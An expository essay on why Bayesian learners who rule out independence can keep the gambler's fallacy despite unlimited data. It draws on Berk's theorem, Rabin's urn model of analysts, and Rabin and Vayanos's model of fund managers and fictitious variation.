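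Under-reacting to evidence does not by itself have this effect. Bervoets and colleagues find that a different rule for under-reacting, which raises probabilities to a power instead of averaging them, has the same long-run behaviour as Bayes' rule. Mixing also cannot help a learner who allows only switch probabilities from 0.55 to 0.7, since every mixture of those models gives a switch at least a 55% chance. Still, their result challenges the view that the fallacy persists because people fail to be good Bayesians, since for some priors it persists because the learner follows Bayes' rule strictly.

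### Why a growing misfit refutes nothing

Suppose the learner who allows only switch probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 has seen 5,000 switches and 5,000 repeats. Each model's likelihood is now smaller than that of a fair coin by a factor of e^204, a number with 89 digits. By ordinary standards both models have failed, but their likelihoods are equal, so a learner who began at even odds between them is still at even odds.

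The posterior probabilities have to add up to one, so any loss of likelihood that all the models share cancels out. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general version, in which the posterior probability of a model after n observations is approximately proportional to

prior × exp(−n[d − d*]),

where d is the model's own divergence rate from the truth and d* is the smallest rate in the support. If every model were worse by the same amount, d and d* would rise together and the posterior would not change.

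Conditioning therefore depends on how well a model predicts the data relative to the learner's other models, not on how well it predicts the data on its own. The 204 nats measure each model against a fair coin, and a learner who has ruled out the fair coin never makes that comparison. The learner could still check whether the data look like anything its models would produce, as statisticians do when they test a fitted model, but Bayes' rule does not include this check.

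Gelman and Shalizi point out that such a learner will not foresee the problem either. It believes that Doob's theorem applies to it and is certain that it will find the truth. In the coin example, it assigns probability zero to a long-run switch rate of one half, which is the rate that will occur. No finite record forces it to recognize its error, because both of its models give every finite sequence of flips a positive probability, so Bayes' rule always yields a posterior.

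### Longer memories and richer models

Two later results extend Berk's theorem to learners with more complicated beliefs. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, allow infinitely many unknowns but keep the observations independent. They show that the posterior still concentrates near the best-fitting model if the prior gives enough probability to models close to it and the class of models is not too complex. The same two quantities determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

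A misspecified learner may even get what it is estimating exactly right. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, a statistician estimates how one quantity depends on another and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, but the estimated relationship still converges to the true one.

Some condition on complexity is necessary. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an earlier result by Grünwald and Langford, who found a classification problem with infinitely many unknowns in which the posterior never recovers. There are so many bad models that one of them is always doing well by luck, so the posterior keeps moving from one to another.

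Shalizi drops the requirement of independent observations. This matters for the gambler's fallacy because many learners who expect reversals consider the whole streak, so a single switch probability cannot describe their models. He replaces the divergence per observation with a divergence rate, which is its long-run average. He shows that the posterior concentrates where this rate is lowest, provided that the average log-likelihoods converge and the prior does not give too much weight to models for which they converge slowly. These conditions depend on the true process as well as the prior, and Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence from the prior alone, so a learner cannot be sure in advance that the theorem applies.

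He also proves an upper limit on how wrong the forecasts can remain. The limit depends only on the lowest divergence rate in the support, so how far the support lies from the truth matters more than whether it contains the truth exactly. In his main example, a process produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length, and the learner considers only models with a finite memory. None of these models is correct, because predicting the next digit may require counting back to the start of an arbitrarily long block. But models with longer memories come as close to the truth as one likes, so the lowest rate is zero and the forecasts become accurate.

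### An investor who has never heard of a random walk

*A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) uses a prior that rules out independence to explain why share prices seem to react too little to a single piece of news and too much to a long series of similar news. In the model, a company's earnings follow a random walk. They rise or fall by a fixed amount each period, and the direction is independent of earlier changes.

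The investor believes instead that the company is always in either a reverting regime, where earnings changes tend to reverse, or a trending regime, where they tend to continue. The investor doesn't know which regime the company is in or when it will switch, but is certain of all the probabilities involved. In the main simulation, the investor believes that a change in earnings has a two-thirds chance of reversing the previous one if the company is in the reverting regime and a one-quarter chance if it is in the trending regime. The investor also believes that the company has a 10% chance per period of leaving the reverting regime and a 30% chance of leaving the trending one.

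Barberis and colleagues trace an investor's beliefs through a random series of earnings. The investor starts by assigning a 50% probability to the reverting regime. After four reversals in a row, that probability rises to 94%, which implies a 61% chance that the next change will be another reversal. Later, five rises in a row lower the probability to 36%, and the implied chance of a reversal falls to about 47%. The investor commits the gambler's fallacy most of the time but switches to the hot-hand belief after a streak.

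These mistakes produce the price patterns that the model was meant to explain. In a simulation of 2,000 companies, the stocks of those with one year of rising earnings returned 3.9 percentage points more the following year than the stocks of those with one year of falling earnings, because investors had not expected the good news to last. After four years of rises or falls, the stocks of companies with rising earnings returned 3.1 points less, because by then investors expected too much of them.

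The learner deciding between 0.4 and 0.6 thinks one of its models holds forever, so its evidence accumulates without limit. This investor also weighs two possibilities, but thinks the regime may change at any time, which makes old earnings irrelevant to the current regime. With the parameters above, the implied chance of a reversal always stays between 45% and 61%, however long the earnings history.

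The investor is uncertain about which regime holds now but certain about the process that generates the regimes. The investor is therefore like the learner who is certain that s = 0.6, except that the single model in the support is more elaborate. This model implies that about 56% of earnings changes will be reversals in the long run. The true figure is 50%, but nothing the investor sees can alter the estimate. If the investor thought instead that the regime never changed, Berk's theorem would imply that the posterior concentrates on the regime closer to the truth. The reverting regime is 0.059 nats per observation from the truth and the trending one 0.144, so the investor would become certain that two thirds of all changes are reversals.

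Barberis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the investor would eventually discover the random walk if the prior allowed for it. They justify excluding the random walk by citing psychological evidence that people learn slowly and struggle to shake off such biases. That evidence supports slow learning better than it supports a prior that makes learning impossible. A prior with a tiny probability on the random walk would also produce the mistakes for a while, and the model does not show which prior better describes real investors.

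### Where the argument from large datasets fails

The belief that enough data will correct any Bayesian rests on an argument that looks sound for a fully observed coin:

1. The learner sees and remembers every flip and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. As flips accumulate, the likelihood of every wrong switch probability becomes vanishingly small compared with that of the true one.
3. A model whose likelihood becomes vanishingly small compared with that of the truth also loses its posterior probability. **(This premise fails.)**
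4. The learner's probabilities always add up to one.
5. Therefore, once the wrong models have lost their probability, the true one must have all of it.

The third premise holds if the truth has a positive prior probability, because the wrong models can then lose their probability to the true one. It cannot be true if a finite support contains only wrong models, because the total probability would fall to zero if they all lost theirs, which contradicts the fourth premise. Gelman and Shalizi describe the missing condition when they write that the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

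For a coin, a Bayesian learner can avoid ruling out independence by giving it even a tiny prior probability, which data can then raise. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that a more general version of this remedy works, in which one reserves a little probability for the hypothesis that all of one's models are wrong. To learn about a hypothesis, a Bayesian needs to know how probable it makes the data, and this hypothesis doesn't determine that. They add that even if one could calculate that probability, including the hypothesis would generally have a large effect on the probabilities of the others.

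Their objection is strong in social science, where nobody can list all the processes that might have produced a set of data. But it is a weak excuse for ruling out independence for a coin, because independence is the simplest hypothesis and makes a definite prediction about every flip.

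## When the data cannot tell two beliefs apart

A learner that has ruled out independence usually makes bad predictions, even if it never abandons the models that produce them. Some false beliefs, however, lead to exactly the right predictions about everything the learner observes, so the learner's evidence cannot count against them.

*Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2007) defines identifiability precisely. Two models are observationally equivalent if every possible set of observations has the same probability under both, and a quantity is identifiable if observationally equivalent models always agree on its value. For example, suppose a measurement follows a bell curve whose mean is the difference between two unknown numbers, μ₁ − μ₂. Enough measurements reveal the difference, but they cannot reveal μ₁ or μ₂, because adding the same amount to both doesn't change the bell curve.

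If one of two equivalent models is true, the other has a KL divergence of zero from the truth, and the observations never change the odds between them. This differs from slow learning, in which the odds do move, and from misspecification, since a learner can have the true model in its support and still be unable to distinguish it from a false one. Only a different kind of observation could help the learner tell the two models apart.

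Dufour and Hsiao slightly overstate the point when they add that data can move a Bayesian's posterior away from the prior only for identifiable quantities. Someone who expects μ₁ and μ₂ both to be near zero, and then learns from the data only that μ₁ − μ₂ = 2, will raise their estimate of μ₁ and lower their estimate of μ₂. But the data do not change the relative odds of any two pairs of values with the same difference.

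### Analysts observed twice

The gambler's fallacy can create this problem when a learner sees a few outcomes from each of many sources instead of many outcomes from one. The standard example comes from *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, working paper 2000, published 2002). Rabin's learner watches financial analysts, each with a fixed success rate θ. An analyst's yearly results are independent, but the learner thinks they are drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, θN of them marked "success", and that the urn is refilled after every two draws.

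A success in the first year therefore leaves fewer success balls for the second, so the learner lowers its estimate of the chance of another success from θ to (θN − 1)/(N − 1). For an analyst who succeeds half the time, an urn of six balls implies a switch probability of 0.6 within each pair of years, and an urn of four implies two thirds. The fallacy disappears as N grows. Rabin admits that refilling the urn on a fixed schedule is artificial, but it keeps the mathematics manageable because the learner then treats successive pairs of results as independent of each other.

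Suppose the urn has four balls and every analyst's true success rate is 1/2. The learner sees two results from each of an endless series of analysts. It thinks an analyst's success rate may be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and it tries to infer how common each rate is.

| Two results | True frequency | Expected if the rate is 1/4 | Expected if the rate is 1/2 | Expected if the rate is 3/4 | Expected from half 1/4 and half 3/4 |
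|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 25% | 0% | 16.7% | 50% | 25% |
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Two failures | 25% | 50% | 16.7% | 0% | 25% |

If all the analysts were average, the learner would expect two thirds of them to have one success and one failure, but only half do. Good and bad analysts have mixed results less often, so the learner infers that such analysts exist. Only the combination in the last column, with no average analysts, fits the data. It also correctly predicts that success then failure and failure then success each occur 25% of the time. Rabin calls the imagined differences between analysts fictitious variation.

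The belief fits because two errors cancel. Drawing without replacement makes an analyst's two results less alike than independent results would be, while differences in skill make them more alike. For an urn of any size, the learner expects mixed results with probability

2 × N/(N − 1) × E[θ(1 − θ)],

where E is the average over analysts. If the average rate is one half, this equals the true figure of one half exactly when the variance of θ is 1/(4N). The imagined standard deviation of skill is then 25 percentage points for an urn of four, about 20 for an urn of six and 5 for an urn of a hundred.

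A learner who allows more success rates may not even be able to settle on one false belief. With an urn of six, at least two populations fit the data perfectly. In one, 62.5% of analysts are average, 18.75% have a success rate of 1/6, and 18.75% have a rate of 5/6. In the other, no analysts are average; five twelfths have a rate of 1/3, five twelfths have a rate of 2/3, one twelfth have a rate of 1/6, and one twelfth have a rate of 5/6. The success rates have a variance of 1/24 in both populations, and pairs of results cannot distinguish them.

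The learner with an urn of four also makes correct forecasts within each pair. After one success, it believes there is a 3/4 chance that the analyst is good. It thinks a good analyst has a 2/3 chance of succeeding again and a bad one has no chance, so its overall forecast is 3/4 × 2/3, or 1/2. Someone who looked only at these forecasts would find no gambler's fallacy.

The mistake would appear if the learner hired an analyst after two successes. The learner would be certain that the analyst was good and would expect a 75% chance of success in the third year, when the true chance is 50%. Rabin uses this error to explain why people pay for financial expertise that does not exist. The error doesn't hurt the learner's predictions of more data like the data it has seen, but it does hurt its hiring decision.

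### What the learner assumes about dependence

Someone who knew that an analyst's results were independent would draw the opposite conclusion from the same table. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give the example of a large collection of coins, each flipped twice, in which the four possible pairs of outcomes are equally common. The average coin must be fair. If the coins varied, matching pairs would outnumber mixed ones, because a coin that lands heads with probability p gives a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. So almost every coin must be almost exactly fair.

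Two flips per coin are enough here only because the coins do not vary. Tian and colleagues show that t flips per coin reveal at most the first t moments of the distribution of biases (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ), however many coins there are. Two flips therefore give only the mean and the variance. If the variance is zero, every coin's bias equals the mean, so the distribution is known. If it is positive, many distributions can share the same mean and variance.

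Suppose a learner is unsure whether results are independent. It gives a 1% probability to the truth, which is that all analysts are average and their results are independent, and 99% to the urn of four with half the analysts good and half bad. The truth is therefore in its support, but after seeing two results from each of a million analysts, the learner still gives it a 1% probability. Rabin remarks that a learner who gave independence any positive probability would eventually believe in it, because the data surprise the learner "immensely in almost every case". Analysts observed twice are an exception. Their results do not surprise this learner, because both beliefs predict the same frequencies for pairs of results.

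The odds stay fixed because the 99% is all on one exact mix of analysts. If the learner spread it evenly over every mix with equal shares of good and bad analysts, most of those mixes would predict too many mixed results and lose probability. If exactly half the analysts showed mixed results, the probability of the truth would rise from 1% to about 21% after 10,000 analysts and 73% after a million. The half-and-half mix would still predict correctly, but the urn hypothesis as a whole would lose probability because the learner had divided the 99% among many mixes, nearly all of them wrong.

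A similar effect can favour one explanation over another within a single model. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers a worker whose poor career has two explanations that fit equally well. Either the worker has no ability, in which case circumstances make no difference, or the worker has some ability that circumstances exactly cancel. Under a smooth prior, the posterior concentrates on the first explanation. That explanation requires only one quantity to take an exact value, whereas the second requires two, so many more possibilities near the first fit the data almost as well. Bayesian updating can therefore favour one explanation even when no observation separates the two, but it favours the simpler and more robust one, which may not be the true one.

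### What longer histories reveal

A third result from each analyst is enough to show that the variation in success rates is fictitious. To match the frequencies of pairs, the learner must believe that success rates have a variance of 1/(4N). It also believes that the third result comes from a refilled urn, so that result is connected with the first two only through the analyst's success rate. The learner therefore expects analysts who did well in the first two years to do better than others in the third, but they do no better. To match this, the learner would have to believe that the variance is zero, which is inconsistent with the frequencies of pairs for any finite urn size.

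The failure is clearest with four results. Two successes followed by two failures make up 1/16 of all histories. In the learner's model with an urn of four, a good analyst cannot fail twice in the same pair of years and a bad one cannot succeed twice, so only an average analyst can produce this history. An average analyst produces it with probability 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36, and no mix of types can make it more likely. The half-and-half belief gives it a probability of zero, so a single analyst with this record is enough to refute that belief.

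If the learner has ruled out independence, it must now settle for the best-fitting mix, which is about 13% good analysts, 13% bad and 74% average. Most of the fictitious variation has gone, but the misfit is now measurable. The best mix loses about 0.089 nats per analyst to the truth. For a learner who does allow independence, about 78 analysts would on average shift the odds a thousandfold in its favour. What matters is therefore the length of each history as well as the number of histories. (The learner may control that length itself, by deciding when to drop an analyst.)

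With very long histories, the error can reverse. Rabin shows that a learner with an urn of four and the same three possible rates eventually concludes that every analyst is average, even when many are not. A good analyst will sooner or later fail in both years of a pair, which the learner thinks no good analyst can do. The learner also thinks bad analysts cannot succeed in both years, as this analyst often does, so it concludes that the analyst is average.

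### One source observed forever

A learner that watches a single analyst forever can tell different success rates apart, because they imply different frequencies of pairs. But it still has the wrong model of how results depend on one another. Since it treats the pairs as independent, Berk's theorem applies, and its posterior settles on the best-fitting rate.

For urns with an even number of balls, Rabin proves that this rate lies between one half and the true rate, and may equal either. The learner therefore never ends up thinking that the source is more extreme than it is, and it finds the truth if the true rate is one half. But if an analyst succeeds three quarters of the time, a learner with an urn of four balls becomes convinced that the rate is one half. The learner sees far too many successes for an average analyst, but it considers this only improbable, whereas it believes that a good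 analyst could never fail twice in one pair.

With an urn of eight balls, a good analyst can fail twice in a pair, and the learner correctly settles on three quarters. Rabin found no case where the learner settled on a wrong rate when the urn for the true rate held at least two balls of each kind. In richer versions, though, the learner can settle on a wrong rate without ever seeing anything it considers impossible. For example, if the urn has a hundred balls and is refilled after every three draws, the learner eventually rejects a true rate of 97% in favour of 96%.

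The order of the successes and failures misleads this learner. Rabin proves that it would always find the true rate if it saw only the total number of each.

In Rabin's model, the probability of the true rate can fall to zero, but a learner who believes in Noor and Payró's self-correcting coin never rules out the true rate. This learner considers a finite list of possible rates and, under each, thinks a flip is more likely if it brings the running proportion of heads closer to that rate. For a real coin, the running proportion approaches the true rate, so from some point on every flip fits the true rate better than any other rate on the list.

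Rabin's learner is misled by the frequency of streaks, and Noor and Payró's learner avoids the problem because it judges each rate by the running proportion. Noor and Payró mistakenly attribute the difference to Rabin's learner expecting the wrong long-run proportion of heads whenever the rate is not one half. Drawing without replacement changes how often results repeat but not their average, as Rabin checks in a footnote. With an urn of four and a rate of 3/4, for instance, the learner expects two successes in two draws half the time and one success the other half, which averages to 3/4 per draw.

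Keeping a positive probability does not guarantee certainty. In a version where only the distance between the running proportion and the rate matters, Noor and Payró find two cases:

- If the belief in self-correction stays equally strong, the learner becomes certain of the true rate.
- If the belief fades faster than 1/n², where n is the number of flips, the learner never becomes certain of any rate.

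In the second case, the possible rates' predictions become alike so quickly that later flips carry little information, and even an infinite sequence provides only a finite amount of evidence about the rate. The early flips may then decide much of what the learner believes forever. This is not a failure of identification, because the possible rates still make different predictions.

In that version, the learner is also not a standard Bayesian, because its probabilities for heads and tails on the next flip need not add up to one. Noor and Payró suggest that people might think this way. Someone might consider HTH more likely as a complete set of three flips than as the start of a hundred, because a longer sequence leaves more time for an early imbalance to correct itself. But their guarantee for this learner does not directly show what would happen to one with coherent probabilities.

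### Doubting the law of large numbers

A learner that doubts that a large sample must resemble its source can also remain unsure after seeing unlimited data. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, the median subject thought that a fair coin had about a one-in-five chance of landing heads between 45% and 55% of the time, whether it was flipped 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The true chance is about one in four for 10 flips and nearly 100% for 1,000.

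Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2014), in *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*, describe a learner with this belief. Even when it knows that a coin's rate is θ, it thinks that each sample has a rate β of its own, drawn from a distribution centred on θ. A huge sample reveals β almost exactly. But the learner regards β as only one draw from the distribution around θ, so it remains unsure of θ. When it compares two possible rates, A and B, its posterior odds converge to

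prior odds × f(β | A)/f(β | B),

where f is the density of β under each rate, evaluated at the proportion that the sample reveals. This ratio is finite, so the prior always matters.

Benjamin and colleagues give a numerical example with a beta distribution whose weight is 10, within the range of 7 to 15 that they estimate from experiments. If the true rate is 60% and the learner initially considers 60% and 40% equally likely, then even after an infinite sample it is only 69% sure of the true rate. An ordinary Bayesian would be equally sure after six heads and four tails. If the two possible rates are instead 80% and 20%, the learner becomes 99.98% sure of the true one. Doubt therefore persists mainly when the rival rates are close together, as they are in the gambler's fallacy.

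One can apply the same model to the record of switches, treating the switch probability as the unknown rate. An endless record in which exactly half the transitions are switches then multiplies the odds of s = 0.5 against s = 0.6 by 1.25, the same factor an ordinary Bayesian gets from a single repeat. A learner who began with a 1% probability of independence would end with about 1.2%. The learner's prior includes independence, and the learner can identify the switch probability and sees every flip, yet it keeps nearly all of its belief in reversals.

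The result depends on the learner treating the whole record as one sample. For a sample of one flip, Benjamin and colleagues' learner makes the same inference as an ordinary Bayesian, so if it treated every transition as a separate sample, it would become certain that the switches were fair. The effect of adding samples is therefore unlimited, even though adding flips to one sample has only a limited effect. With Rabin's analysts, by contrast, it helped to have more results from each analyst but not to have more analysts.

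Such a learner may also never collect the data. Benjamin and colleagues show that it would pay less for a very large sample than an ordinary Bayesian would, because it does not expect the sample to settle the question. They use this to explain why someone buying a car might ask a friend instead of consulting a survey of thousands of owners. But they had little evidence on how people group observations into samples, so their model does not specify whether a lifetime of coin flips would count as one sample or many.

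## Beliefs about a changing state that make up for missing reversals

Someone who watches a single source for a long time can also see fictitious variation, by coming to believe that the source changes. In Rabin's urn model, each analyst's success rate stays fixed, so the learner can explain streaks only by believing that analysts differ. Rabin and Vayanos allow the source to change over time, and ask what a learner who is certain that luck reverses will believe after seeing infinitely many independent outcomes. The answer depends on what the learner already knows about how fast the source changes, and knowing more can make its forecasts worse.

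### The fund and its managers

Their running example is an investor who watches the yearly returns of a mutual fund run by a team of managers. The return s in year t is the team's average ability θ plus luck ε:

sₜ = θₜ + εₜ.

Ability is the hidden state. It changes as managers leave and newcomers arrive:

θₜ = ρθₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(μ + ηₜ).

The persistence ρ is the share of managers who stay from one year to the next, μ is long-run average ability, and η is the difference between the newcomers' ability and μ. The variance of η measures how much managers differ. If it is zero, all managers are equally good, and returns are independent no matter how often the team changes. For now, we assume that the true variance is zero.

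Luck is independent from year to year, but the investor believes that it follows

εₜ = ωₜ − αρ[εₜ₋₁ + δρεₜ₋₂ + (δρ)²εₜ₋₃ + …],

where ω is a fresh shock, α is the reversal parameter, and δ controls how quickly older luck stops mattering. The persistence ρ appears in this equation because the investor expects each manager's own luck to balance out. One manager's good year does not make a successor due for a bad one, so the more managers leave, the weaker the expected reversal.

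The evidence for this last assumption is mixed. Rabin and Vayanos cite experiments by Gold and Hester in which people strongly expected a reversal from a coin they had just seen flipped, but expected it much less from a new coin. At the racetrack, however, people bet less on the favourite when favourites have won the previous two races, even though the horses are different.

To find values for α and δ, Rabin and Vayanos imagine someone who watches 100 coins flipped together, with heads counting as +1 and tails as −1. A total of 10 means 55 coins landed heads. In Rapoport and Budescu's data, the average implied chance of heads is 40.1% after a head and 59.9% after a tail. An observer who applies these figures to each of the 100 coins expects 49.01 heads next time, or a total of −1.98. So a total of 10 lowers the forecast by about 2, which makes α about 0.2. The influence of older flips shrinks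 to 62% of its size at the first step back and to 74% of what remains at the second, so Rabin and Vayanos set δ at 0.7.

### Choosing the least bad forecasts

The investor is certain of α and δ but has to learn the other four quantities: the persistence, the average ability, and the variances of ability and luck. Rabin and Vayanos prove that the average log-likelihood per year of any set of values converges to

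F = −½[ln(2πv) + (σ² + e)/v].

Here v is the variance of next year's return around the investor's forecast, as implied by those values, σ² is the variance around the best possible forecast, and e is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. As in Berk's theorem, the posterior concentrates on the values with the highest F.

If the investor's prior allows any overall level of variance, F is highest when e is as small as possible and v equals σ² + e. The investor therefore finds the most accurate forecasts that the belief in reversals permits and correctly estimates how far returns will fall from them, but mistakes the remaining error for extra luck. Each year brings ½ ln(1 + e/σ²) nats of evidence against the investor's model, relative to the true one.

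### When managers might leave every year

If the investor considers every value of ρ possible, the posterior concentrates on ρ = 0, the belief that there is a new team every year. The expected reversal has strength αρ, so under this belief it is zero and the forecasts are exactly right. No further returns can then count against the belief, even though it is false.

The investor never finds out how much managers differ. If the whole team is new each year, ability and luck both start over, and the investor can learn only the sum of their variances from returns. Similarly, a learner without the fallacy cannot tell whether returns are independent because managers are all alike or because none of them stay. The investor who believes in reversals can also conclude that managers are all alike, but must then also believe that they all leave every year.

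The result also holds if reversals continue after a manager leaves. In an appendix, Rabin and Vayanos let luck reverse at full strength whatever the turnover, and a second false theory fits perfectly. In this theory, half of the team's ability carries over each year (the persistence is δ − α, or 0.5), and the variance of newcomers' ability is about 0.74 times the variance of returns. After a surprisingly good year, an investor who holds this theory expects better ability and worse luck in equal amounts. Both effects then halve each year, so they cancel in every future year.

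The investor would still commit the fallacy if they learned that a particular manager had stayed on after a lucky year, because they would then expect that manager's luck to turn.

### When the investor knows that managers stay

Most investors know that fund managers usually keep their jobs for more than a year. Suppose the investor is certain, correctly, that ρ is at least 0.6. The investor's prior then rules out the theory that made the forecasts perfect.

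When α is small, a return one point above average k years ago changes the investor's forecast by about

α × ρᵏ × (x − δᵏ⁻¹) points,

where x grows with the imagined differences between managers. The good return suggests that able managers joined the fund, which raises the forecast through x. It also suggests good luck that must reverse, which lowers the forecast through δᵏ⁻¹. Past returns are really irrelevant, so the best values are those that make the sum of the squares of these effects as small as possible.

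Every effect contains ρᵏ, so the smallest permitted persistence is best, and the investor settles on 0.6. No value of x can remove the effects altogether, because δᵏ⁻¹ falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49 as returns recede into the past while x stays the same. The best compromise is x = 0.856, and it requires the investor to believe that managers differ. For a lower bound b on persistence, the imagined variance of ability is αz times the variance of luck, where

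z = (1 + b)²/(1 − b²δ).

With b = 0.6, z is 2.56/0.748, or about 3.4. Multiplying z by 0.2 gives an imagined variance of about 0.68 times the variance of luck, even though all managers are equally good.

This formula is an approximation for small α. Rabin and Vayanos also solve the problem numerically for a fund whose annual return relative to a passive fund has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from luck alone. The investor comes to believe that managers' abilities have a standard deviation of 3.66 points, so the variance ratio is 0.54. The investor would expect a manager one standard deviation above average to beat a manager one standard deviation below average by 7.3 points a year.

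The imagined differences would be smaller if people believe in reversals less strongly than the made-up sequences suggest. After one head, the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study leaned only about half as far towards a reversal as in those sequences, which implies an α of about 0.1 and halves the approximate variance ratio to 0.34.

When α is 0.2, fictitious variation hides the fallacy very well. An investor who accepted a persistence of 0.6 but thought all managers were equally good would typically make forecast errors of about 0.66 points. Imagining that managers differ reduces the typical error to 0.19 points. Even an investor who thought returns might be independent would need about 9,500 years of data, on average, to shift the odds a thousandfold in favour of independence.

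### When the state never changes

The investor may instead be certain that the team and its ability never change, so that ρ is 1. People usually assume the same of a coin, since they don't expect anyone to replace it between flips. With this belief, the investor cannot explain the missing reversals. They can still learn the average return correctly, but they will always expect reversals at full strength, and their forecasts of the fund are typically wrong by 1.4 points.

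All three investors make the same mistake about luck, but the one who knows the least about turnover makes the best forecasts. Forecasts get steadily worse as an investor's knowledge of persistence becomes more precise. By the small-α approximation, the typical error is about 0.4 points for an investor who knows that ρ is at least 0.8, and about 0.7 points for one who knows that it is at least 0.9.

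Rabin and Vayanos call it ironic that a correct belief can lead the investor astray. This could not happen if the prior included the true model, because learning a fact removes only the models that contradict it, and the true model never does. But a learner who has already ruled out the true model relies on the best of the false ones, and learning a fact can remove that model.

The same thing can happen through observation. If the fund published its managers' names, the investor who thought that everyone left each year would learn that most stay. This more accurate belief would make the investor's forecasts of returns worse. A larger dataset can therefore bring the gambler's fallacy back if the new data show how long the state lasts and the learner still never questions its belief in reversals.

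### How a belief in reversals produces a hot-hand belief

An investor who knows that managers stay does not expect a reversal after every streak. With a persistence of 0.6, x is 0.856. A high return last year lowers the forecast, because 0.856 is less than 1, but a high return the year before raises it, because 0.856 is more than 0.7. High returns in earlier years also raise it. The investor therefore expects a worse year after one good year, but expects another good year after a long run of them, because the combined effect of the older returns is larger than that of the latest one.

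The next table gives the forecasts for the following year, relative to the average, after a run of returns that were each 5 points above average. They come from solving the model exactly with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.7. (The investor who thinks that a new team arrives each year would always forecast an average return.)

| Good years in a row | Forecast if the team never changes | Forecast if persistence is at least 0.6 |
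|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −1.70 | just below 0 |
| 3 | −2.19 | +0.10 |
| 5 | −2.77 | +0.22 |
| 10 | −3.24 | +0.28 |

Rabin and Vayanos prove that this change from the gambler's fallacy to a hot-hand belief occurs for any positive lower bound on persistence, if α is small. When a streak doesn't reverse, the investor becomes more confident that better managers have arrived. The investor expects luck to turn quickly but new managers to stay for a while, so the belief in better managers eventually has the larger effect.

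*Mislearning from Censored Data* gives a basketball version. A player who makes 70% of free throws will make four in a row 24% of the time. A fan who thinks such streaks are much rarer will conclude that a player who has just made four in a row is temporarily better than usual, and will expect the next shot to go in too.

The change takes longer when the investor is sure that managers stay longer. With a lower bound of 0.9, the approximate formula implies that the expected reversal grows for the first three good years and that the investor starts to expect a continuation only after nine. Rabin and Vayanos point out that an experiment by Asparouhova, Hertzel and Lemmon also found this early growth. By contrast, in Barberis and colleagues' model of investors who switch between two regimes, the expected reversal can only shrink as a streak gets longer. That model also assumes both tendencies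 from the start, whereas here the hot-hand belief follows from the belief in reversals.

There is little direct evidence that one belief causes the other. Rabin and Vayanos cite a 1961 experiment by Ward Edwards in which people watched a very long series of independent outcomes without being told how it was produced. Their predictions changed over time as if they had come to believe in a hot hand. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* favours a similar account, in which people expect reversals from a source with a known, fixed rate and repetitions from one whose rate is uncertain or may change. According to the paper, the main obstacle to testing this account is that researchers do not know in advance how firmly people believe that an unfamiliar source has a particular rate.

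### Paying for managers who add nothing

Rabin and Vayanos use fictitious variation to explain why people buy actively managed funds. Studies they cite find that the average active fund earns 0.35 to 1.64 percentage points a year less than a comparable passive one. Suppose stock returns are independent, but an investor has come to believe that each stock's expected return drifts. The investor will then think that past returns predict future ones, and that it is worth paying a manager to track past returns.

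A second puzzle is harder for the model to explain: investors move money into funds that have recently done well, although past returns hardly predict future ones. In the basic model, investors take money out after one good year because they expect the luck to reverse, and put money in only over longer horizons. Believing in imagined differences between managers cannot remove this early outflow, because the investor believes in them only as far as this improves the fit to the data. If every past return had a positive effect on the forecast, a belief in smaller differences would fit better.

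Rabin and Vayanos therefore add a belief that investors hold before they see any of the fund's returns, which is that managers differ in ability because some study past stock returns and others do not. For a fund that chooses monthly among 50 stocks, they calculate that an investor with the fallacy would expect managers who study past returns to earn an extra 9.23 points a year. If half of managers do so, ability has a standard deviation of 4.62 points, more than the 3.66 that the fund's own returns would suggest. Investors who are certain that managers differ by at least this much move money into the fund after good returns at every horizon. This removes the conflict with the evidence, but only by giving investors a second fixed belief, whose strength depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

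### When ability really does vary

If managers differ in ability and stay for a while, good returns tend to follow good returns. An investor who allows every value of the persistence ρ can no longer settle on zero, because zero would mean a new team each year, which could not explain this correlation. No permitted values make the investor's forecasts perfect. When α and the true variation in ability are small, the investor settles on a ρ between zero and the true value, and overestimates how much ability changes from year to year.

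Suppose that 80% of managers stay each year and that the variance of newcomers' ability equals the variance of luck. The approximate formulas then imply that the investor thinks only about two thirds stay and overestimates the variance of yearly changes in ability by a factor of about four.

Compared with a learner without the fallacy, this investor underreacts to short streaks because they expect a reversal. The investor overreacts to longer streaks, taking them as evidence of a big change in ability. The investor underreacts again to very long streaks, thinking that the good managers responsible for the early returns have mostly left. In numerical solutions with a stronger belief in reversals, the initial underreaction can disappear, because the investor imagines such large changes in ability that they overreact even to a short streak.

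### A fixed belief that the model does not explain

Dorst's objection to models that never explain the error they start from applies to Rabin and Vayanos's model. He adds that they give no reason why the fixed belief is in reversals rather than continuations. He also argues that their model does not by itself predict that people with more experience of a process come closer to treating its outcomes as independent.

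Rabin and Vayanos start from the belief in reversals and defend that choice by citing experiments with coins. If the hot-hand belief were more basic, they argue, one would have to explain why it does not arise with fair coins. This is a good reason to treat the belief in reversals as more basic, but it does not explain where that belief comes from, so Dorst's objection stands.

A footnote in Rabin's earlier paper offers a milder reading, on which people understand independent processes but underestimate how common they are. The belief would then be an ordinary factual mistake. Because people would still give independent processes some probability above zero, data could raise their estimate.

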